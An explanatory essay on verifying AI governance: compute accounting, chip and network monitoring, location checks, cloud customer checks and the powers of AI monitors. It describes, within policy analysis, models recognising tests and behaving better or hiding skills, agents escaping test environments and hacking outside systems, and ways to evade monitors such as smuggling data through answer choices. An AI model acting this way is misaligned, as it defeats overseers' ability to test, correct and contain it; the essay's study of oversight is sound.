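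For licence-plate records, a city could give shares of the decryption key to the police, a court and a privacy regulator. A sheriff who wanted to trace a woman's movements would then have to persuade at least one outsider. The city would need a separate key for each day's records, or better, for each car's, because otherwise one approved search would unlock all of them.

### Structured transparency

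*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains how such tools can fit together. It argues that people often have to choose between privacy and openness only because they share information too crudely. It proposes arranging who can learn what, when and for which purpose, and divides this task into five parts.

| Part | What it means | Warhead inspection | Court orders |
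|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can use data without seeing it | Nobody records the warhead's image during the inspection | Appeal courts add up numbers they can't read |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't reveal the data behind it | The reading is flat | A total doesn't identify a suspect |
| Input verification | The data are genuine | The reference comes from a randomly chosen missile | Judges sign their orders |
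| Output verification | The result follows correctly from the data | The inspector assigns the preloads and tests the detectors | Anyone can check the proofs |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | Both sides guard the reference | Several parties hold shares of a key |

The list is useful mainly because a system can do well on four parts and fail on the fifth. Output privacy is easy to overlook. If a rural district's published total rises from zero to one, a local drug gang may guess who the target is, even if the courts calculated the total in complete secrecy. Frankle and colleagues suggest grouping the figures differently, for example by type of crime, and warn against publishing them too often.

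### False entries, bad rules and failed tests

Input verification is the hardest part to do with mathematics. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. If the police send the company a different request from the one they logged, the company can see the difference and report it. But if the two collude, they can log nothing, or log consistent lies. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the trial judge, who can ask for the log entries when prosecutors present the evidence. That wouldn't help much with intelligence searches, which rarely lead to a trial. Similarly, a company proving something about its AI training runs could leave out the one that mattered.

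A proof can also be correct when the rule behind it is bad. The proofs that Frankle and colleagues built can show that a request names the same email address as an order, but not that the judge had good reason to sign the order. Programmers could add other rules if they were precise enough for a computer to check, but "necessary and proportionate" is not. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park consider the more extreme case of laws that are themselves secret. Cryptography might assure citizens that officials obey such a law, but citizens still couldn't tell whether they approved of the law.

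Finally, someone has to decide what to do when a check fails. If a warhead test wrongly rejects 5% of genuine warheads, about ten out of 200 will fail the first time. Retests would clear most of them, but the host may refuse, saying that each failed reading exposes more of the design. That concern could be sincere, or the object could be a fake. Marleau and colleagues add that a host might fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others uncertain. A treaty therefore has to state in advance how many retests the host must allow and what follows if an object keeps failing. Otherwise the two governments will have to argue about these rules after a failed test, when they have the most reason to suspect each other.

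## What can be measured in AI development

An AI model is harder to monitor than a warhead, which an inspector can put in front of a detector. The model is a very large file of numbers that its owner can copy to another building within hours, and the ideas behind it may fit on a few pages. Most proposals for monitoring AI therefore concentrate on *compute*, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. Compute comes from chips that are expensive, hard to make and difficult to hide in large numbers.

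### Why proposals start with chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numbers until it performs well on a huge amount of data. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs use so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the operations can be counted. Few companies make the chips, and as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced ones.

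Some laws already rely on this count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and this gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US order required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures from the developers. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

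### What a count of operations misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute each year, so the models that fall under a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A model can become more capable while it runs, for example by working through a problem in many steps or choosing the best of several answers, and a count of training operations doesn't capture these gains.

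Some small models are also dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a lot of harmless academic and business work.

Training also doesn't have to happen in one place. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with the leading ones, and Ansari cites research that found it unclear whether the method can keep up with them. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers keep deposits below $10,000.

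Compute is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It is more useful for telling a monitor where to look.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what a monitor would have to establish. They consider only large projects, meaning thousands of chips for several months, and leave open who the monitor would be. The monitored party first declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it used them for. The monitor then checks four claims:

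1. **The declared work happened as described.** A company that says it trained a weather model might have trained something else.
2. **The declared work met the rule.** The rule might require, for example, that a model pass a test for help with biological weapons before its wide release.
3. **The declared clusters did no other large work.**
4. **There are no large undeclared clusters.**

If all four claims are true, a large violation could only have happened as the sum of small ones in several places. But a cheat will look for the weakest check, so excellent tests of declared models are of little use if nobody is looking for hidden data centers. Toamasina's customs office had this problem when outsiders ran its draw honestly but some declarations were never entered in it.

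### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle support all four checks, so if one failed, others might still detect a violation.

| Layer | What it observes | What else it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The code, data and models that a chip processes | The model itself and the company's methods | Parts exist, but are probably not secure enough |
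| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The same secrets, and possibly users' data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | How busy a site is and roughly what it is doing | Can be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Trade secrets unrelated to the violation | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
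| Interviews | Employees' answers and contradictions between them | The same, and more pressure on individuals | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems, informants | Potentially anything | Agencies already do it |

**Chip features** would give the clearest view. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, which could record everything the chip runs. *Confidential computing* could let a monitor test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

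People keep finding ways around such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between rivals, the company that designed the chips may also be working with the state that owns them.

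**Network taps and analog sensors** avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both sides can inspect and keep simple. But the monitor still has to infer from the outside what the chips are doing. One way to test a company's account is to repeat random parts of a declared training run on a protected computer and check whether the results match. A company might be able to defeat this backcheck with a convincing record of work it never did, so researchers are still developing tests to detect fake records.

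**Whistleblowers and interviews** require no new technology, and large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. But a state could intercept witnesses' messages or watch who contacts the monitor, so Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the monitor has secured. Everyone's visits would be equally long so that nobody stands out. There, employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they know. The Fair Food Program protects farmworkers similarly by interviewing at least half of those present.

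A government could get around this by giving the forbidden work to a small, loyal team. This becomes easier as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people need to know.

**National intelligence** doesn't depend on the other side's cooperation, but it is hard for third parties to check. It also has no agreed limit on what the agency may learn, a problem that badly damaged the inspections in Iraq.

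### Accounting for the chips' time

To check that a declared cluster did nothing else, a monitor can compare the work it could have done with the work its owner declared. The amount of computing is:

operations = number of chips × maximum speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

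10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the company declares only 2.7 × 10^25 operations. It may have run its chips at 35% instead of 40%, or it may have used an eighth of their working capacity for something secret. If the monitor can't tell 35% from 40%, the company can hide about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is more than six times the number used to train BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, though still below the EU's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the same five-point error would let the company hide 4 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

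Assuming a higher utilisation can make an honest company look guilty. If the monitor assumes 45% and the company manages only 40%, the company can't explain a ninth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could help such a company become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the company would save on power.

A monitor could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips use. But the power needed per operation depends on the type of work, the temperature and the chip's age. The monitor could instead compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. That needs more precise sensors, and it might be possible to imitate the pattern.

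Combining these methods should reduce the error, but nobody has shown by how much. For now, this kind of accounting suits rules about very large projects, where an error of a few percent is tolerable.

### Recording everything that goes in and out

Secret work inside a data center is of limited use if the results can't leave. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

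1. The device computes a hash of the content passing through and sends only the hashes to the monitor.
2. The company stores the original content.
3. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching content.
4. The company sends that content to a protected facility, which checks that it matches the hash and that the declared work really produces it. The monitor never sees the content.

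Checking a random sample of a company's records can be enough to detect misreporting. If the company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

As with the information barrier for warheads, each side must be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the device. This design splits the light in the optical fibres, so it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The company gets its own copy of the signal going to the monitor and can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The monitor can observe the company's equipment in the same way, and neither can interfere with the other's copy.

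The company might also try to hide messages in the labels attached to each packet of data, or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites the labels with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two to produce the random numbers, so neither side controls the result.

The biggest remaining gap is in the content of models' answers. A model can often give several slightly different answers that all look legitimate, and a company could hide information in the choice between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a company could smuggle out a large model this way within days. Making models' answers exactly repeatable would close much of the gap, and developers have made progress on that.

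Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would need guards or cameras to ensure the company has no other connection. It would not help against a secret project whose useful result is very short, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### How much of the hardware exists

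Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify its use or enforce limits on it, based on published research up to 2026.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering work | Identity checks on cloud customers, location checks, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Counters inside chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
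| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically |

The methods a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least ready. Counters inside chips, for example, might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a training run followed the rules without revealing the run itself, are too slow for computations of this size.

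"Usable now" also assumes a fairly cooperative company. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against someone trying to fool it.

Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. That seems right, since a state with a good laboratory can probably break into one chip but can't easily break into thousands unnoticed. But a state that secretly altered the design before manufacture could compromise every chip at once, and an inspector might never find out.

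### Limits on research

Controlling chips wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. It starts from a draft treaty, which Scher helped write, to prevent the premature development of AI far more capable than humans.

The experiments can be tiny. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed no more than eight high-end chips, or around 10^21 operations in total. The five-point error in the example above could hide nearly 4,000 experiments of that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such small cluster in the world.

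But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters. If a treaty body already monitors those clusters, it can review the code for each large training run and look for methods unknown before the ban. This review wouldn't catch the original research, but it would make the results harder to use.

Scher lists 28 measures. For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look most useful. For known AI companies, Scher favours software that reviews code and alerts a person only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also work at the companies full time, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

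These measures are much more intrusive than counting chips. Monitors can learn little about what anyone thinks from a record of chip use, but some of Scher's measures would have them read researchers' code and notes, interview them and approve papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant, which would at least limit the number of people involved. But that assumes AI systems don't take over the research, and they are already doing more of it.

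### Smuggled chips

Investigators who look for smuggled AI chips already face a problem similar to finding undeclared clusters. Since 2022 the US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it later decided to allow sales of one powerful chip, the H200 (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the schemes that investigators and journalists have discovered.

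Nvidia is the main maker of these chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

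Inspections can miss this too. In December 2026 US prosecutors charged a Chinese electronics executive with helping to divert servers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the smugglers used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Prosecutors have yet to prove this in court. If they are right, the inspectors had much the same problem as someone who counts warheads but can't tell real ones from fakes.

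### Checking where a chip is

Timing a chip's replies could help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending the message, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back. The chip is therefore no more than 600 km away and can't be in China.

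A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be up to 6,000 km away or nearby on a bad connection. A replica server without the right chip would fail the check, but so would a genuine server that is switched off, so someone would have to investigate any failure.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timed replies with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip, including GPS. They judged only timed replies and physical inspections to be good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement. Inspectors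 can use suspicious replies to decide where to go.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called its requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

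Location checks can help catch chip smugglers, but they can't show who is using a chip over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Location checks also carry a risk of function creep. Some proposals would go further and disable chips that can't prove where they are. Countries that import chips would then depend on whoever could disable those chips, so they have good reason to object even to a system that at first only checks locations.

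### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud providers can more easily tell who is using their chips. They already record how many each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Under a proposal that Ansari describes, they would also confirm the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. They could add up the hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

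The 2023 US order, which is no longer in force, included identity checks for foreign customers. In April 2026 Ansari still rated such checks as needing engineering work, mainly because providers would have to coordinate. A developer could in theory have split BLOOM's training into 58 runs, each small enough to escape attention. To detect this, providers would have to share information about their customers, which they may not want to do and which would create a new database that someone could misuse. The checks also miss companies that own their chips, and customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

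Still, this should be easier than monitoring bank accounts. A bank may have to find a hundred launderers among a million customers, while few customers rent thousands of chips for months. A provider could have a person review each of these few, so false alarms would be less of a problem. This would no longer hold if the threshold were low enough to include ordinary businesses.

### When models recognise the test

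Even if a monitor knows exactly which model a company trained, it still has to find out whether the model is safe, usually by giving it tasks and seeing what it does. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher points out that the field lacks evaluation methods that work reliably on such models, citing Anthropic's 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model among other sources.

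Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test. A model may pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it, and recognising a test doesn't always mean behaving differently. But if the model does behave better when it recognises one, a clean result can be nearly worthless. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. A monitor gives it 100 tests:

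| Tests the model recognises | Tests that show its normal behaviour | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.003% |
| 90 | 10 | 35% |
| 97 | 3 | 73% |

Running more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because the model recognises most of those too. A test can still show that a model is able to give dangerous help, but a good result is much harder to interpret. The model may be safe, behaving well only for the test, or hiding a skill that the test was meant to measure. Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

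A company might submit a safe model for testing and then release a different one. Hardware checks could help detect this by comparing the hashes of the two models, but a hash doesn't show how a model behaves when it detects no signs of being tested.

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and a monitor could similarly check AI models in ordinary use by examining a random sample of real conversations and tasks. But these contain users' private messages and companies' secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually examine these records inside a protected facility, because operators could erase an AI's memory afterwards and release only its conclusion. Someone would first have to test whether the AI auditor was reliable, and it too might recognise that it was being tested.

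## Who would monitor AI developers, and who would check them

Someone who checks a model by reading real conversations also reads what its users wrote in private. So it matters who that person is, who pays them and what they can do with what they learn. In Europe and the US, several monitors can look inside AI companies in late 2026 or will soon be able to:

| Monitor | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may do |
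|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | EU law | EU budget | Documents, code and the model itself | Fine a company, or take a model off the market |
| Outside experts working for the AI Office | The Commission | The Commission | What the Commission has asked for | Evaluate the model for the Commission |
| New York's AI office, from 2027 | The state | A levy on large developers | Incident reports and risk summaries | Fine companies that don't register; the attorney general handles other violations |
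| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company | Evidence on whether the company follows its own safety plan | Report the result |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | What companies agree to show | Test models and give advice |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of tasks. The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the office's powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a company, and if those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet, Google's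 parent company, the maximum fine would be more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for a model's source code, its *weights* (the numbers that make up the model) and the computers that host it. They can also ask for everything the company's own employees can use. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

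The Commission picks its outside experts through an open call or from a scientific panel of 60. It must consider whether an expert shares owners or staff with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with one during at least the past 12 months. The company can object to an expert but can't choose one. This avoids the main flaw in Gujarat's old audits, where the plant picked its own auditor.

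The AI Office may not have enough people for the job. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are testing these powers. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations, also during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic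 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The EU AI Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced alongside *Article 89*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission, the monitor with the strongest powers, can't use them during testing, which is when both models escaped.

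### American states and the company's own auditor

New York's law may cover that stage better. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, these companies must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. But the new office will rely mainly on what companies tell it. The penalties are also small: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

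California has similar rules but allows 15 days to report an incident. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law includes rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the company hires the auditor, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude an auditor who also sells the company other services, but any auditor still has a conflict because the company pays for the audit.

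The audits also measure each company against its own published safety plan, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly fail its audit, while one that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons can. TechNet, an industry group, warned that Illinois would be asking private firms to make highly subjective judgments about safety without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

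The Illinois audits may never start, because a Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has been slow, though. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

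### Testing institutes and employees

The UK's AI Security Institute can't force a company to cooperate. This makes it less dangerous, because it can't sell a company permission to release a model, but it also means the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that outside evaluators can usually only put questions to a model and read its answers. The institute's pilot of confidential computing with Anthropic showed one way to give evaluators more access.

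Employees often know more than any evaluator, but their protection depends on where they work. California protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, while New York's AI law doesn't. Illinois requires companies to have an internal process for anonymous reports, which helps only if the managers who receive them want to fix the problem. The EU lets people who work with AI companies report directly to the AI Office, which promises to keep the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

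Paying AI whistleblowers a share of the fine, as US courts can do for ship crews, would not work well with state penalties because they are too small. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year and expects to be out of work for two years after reporting stands to lose $800,000. If the chance of a fine is 40%, the reward would have to exceed $2 million to make up for that loss, which is twice California's maximum penalty. A European fine could easily cover the reward, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, and 1% of that would be enough.

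### What a monitor could do with its access

The simplest misuse is theft. A competitor could learn something about a model from a stolen inspection report, but a thief with the model's weights could run it. The EU's rules make theft by people working for the monitor harder to detect, because the Commission may require a company to switch off any logs that would record what the Commission's inspectors do. There is a good reason for this, since a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. But the article that allows it doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log. Inspectors could instead post sealed commitments to a log that a court can open later, which would hide the tests from the company while still allowing the inspectors to be checked.

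An inspector who visits every leading developer learns how each one works and could pass one company's methods to another. An official could help a company even more by delaying its rival. When there are only a handful of leading firms, a delay of a few months could be worth billions, and it would look much like ordinary caution.

A government could also use safety powers for political ends. If officials can block an unsafe model, they can hint that a model that criticises the president looks unsafe. Monitors can also face pressure not to act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google in a separate competition case. The AI Office now has to decide whether to investigate two more American companies.

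Ordinary users have the least say. The AI Office reasonably asks companies how they monitor the use of their models. But a company can monitor use thoroughly only by analysing people's conversations, including those about medical and legal problems. Once a company has stored and labelled these conversations, police can ask for them too. Licence-plate cameras were similarly repurposed to trace a woman who had had an abortion.

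### The case against a central monitor

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in dangerous ways. Critics like him can point to many past abuses of monitoring. For example, FBI agents searched for protesters and political donors even though the United States had independent courts, a free press and written rules against it. A government that controls the monitor can pressure every AI company at once, while a company that breaks a safety rule does damage through its own models.

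Regulating AI also gives officials unusually wide discretion. A factory can show that its emissions are under the limit, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI model is safe. An official who wants to block a model can therefore always find something to worry about, and the company can't prove them wrong. Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with this, but a small rival or an open-source project might give up.

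This is a strong argument against letting any single body license or block models as it likes, but a much weaker one against inspection. A few companies already have a great deal of power over AI, and until recently they mostly monitored themselves. When their agents escaped in 2026, other organisations got hacked. The critics' argument is a good reason to limit what monitors can do with what they find.

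### Limits on the monitor

One way to limit monitoring is to cover only very large projects. New York's thresholds leave out small developers, and its law exempts universities doing academic research. This spares most people from inspection without weakening oversight much, since few of them could train a leading model. But the revenue threshold would also let a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell escape the heavier duties, however large its models.

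Confidential analysis would limit what inspectors learn. For example, a program that both sides have read could count how often a model helps users with weapons, without anyone reading the conversations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could run such checks in a special facility, which industry and civil society groups would inspect to make sure nothing leaks.

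Separating detection from enforcement makes extortion harder, because an inspector who can't block a model has less to threaten a company with. New York partly separates the two by having one office receive the reports while the attorney general seeks most of the penalties. In the EU, the Commission does both. It requests the documents, evaluates the model, decides whether the company broke the rules and sets the fine. Combining the roles is faster, and a monitor with no powers may be ignored, as most methane alerts are. A reasonable compromise would be to let inspectors publish their findings and require enforcers to respond by a deadline.

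Any shutdown could also require approval from several parties. The risks depend on whether the parties must agree to stop a project or to let it start. Suppose five governments share control of a large data center. If all five must approve each training run, any one of them can block a rival's project for selfish reasons. Requiring all five to approve a shutdown instead would let any government protect its own company's dangerous model. Requiring three of the five avoids both vetoes but may take too long in an emergency. One body could therefore be allowed to order a halt of a few days, which only a court or a majority of the parties could extend. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases would be safer with such a rule.

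### A data center that rivals check together

A court can restrain the Commission, but no court can restrain the US or China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind Harack and colleagues' report, has proposed a technical substitute, a data center that two rival states build, inspect and guard together. It would work like this:

1. The state under inspection runs its AI projects in its own data centers. Equipment there produces a cryptographic commitment for all the code and data it uses.
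2. Later, it sends the original code and data to the shared data center in encrypted form.
3. The shared data center checks that they match the commitments.
4. The other state sends its tests, which may also be secret.
5. The tests run, and only the results come out.

The tests have to be secret partly because a state that knew them could prepare for them, and partly because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge.

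A secret test could itself be used for spying. Each pass or fail result answers only one yes-or-no question, but a thousand tests can answer a thousand. Those answers could reveal whether a model was trained on submarine recordings, though they wouldn't be nearly enough to reconstruct the model. Harack and colleagues therefore call for ways to prove that a secret test does exactly what its owner says, and they accept that these methods may never be perfect.

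Military computers are even harder to monitor, because a state won't reveal where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect before the owner drove it to a secret place. Sensors would then report any tampering. But a rival could set off a small earthquake and use the exact time the sensors detected it to calculate the container's location. Their report calls this idea highly speculative.

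The report estimates that states can't verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Harack warns that the confidential computing in today's chips wasn't designed to withstand an attack by a great power. Limits on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

### Better analysis detects more and reveals more

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will settle the matter. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the US and China each declare any very large training run in advance, so that neither is surprised. A joint technical body would compare the declarations with records of chip use.

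The software that detects a hidden training run in those records can also extract other information from them. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a crisis. A monitor can combine all this with satellite images and job adverts, or store it until better software is available.

Daley describes a feedback loop. Suppose an agreement needs a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run, and better software raises the chance from 40% to 60%, which should make a deal possible. But the monitored state realises the software could also expose its military projects, so it hands over less data, and the chance falls back to 40%. The other state then demands more access, which makes the monitored state more nervous. Opponents of the deal can point to the remaining doubt and insist on a standard that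 no inspection could meet.

Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls *filterability*. Before an agreement takes effect, the technical body would have to state what each monitoring method can reveal beyond compliance, and test how much more could be learned by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data. It would also have to limit how long it keeps records. The inspected state could then audit what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on, which Iraq had no means of doing with UNSCOM.

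Filterability can't stop a state from using its own spies and satellites, and Daley admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined government. The Oxford data center would help with part of the problem, since the raw records would never leave it, but a rival could still combine the results with what it learned elsewhere. Neither idea would help if one state expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage, because that state would have no reason to give its rival any warning.

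### What governments have agreed so far

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

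An incident channel could help, because either government could ask about an escaped agent before assuming that the other had attacked. But the two governments have not publicly agreed on any limit to AI development, let alone on inspectors. The promise about military decisions is among the hardest to verify, since a rival would have to see how weapons and command systems work.

Britain wants to go further. In his November speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027. It is still only a proposal. Open questions include who would choose the checkers and whether they could enter a data center in Texas or Shenzhen.

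### Would older methods work for AI?

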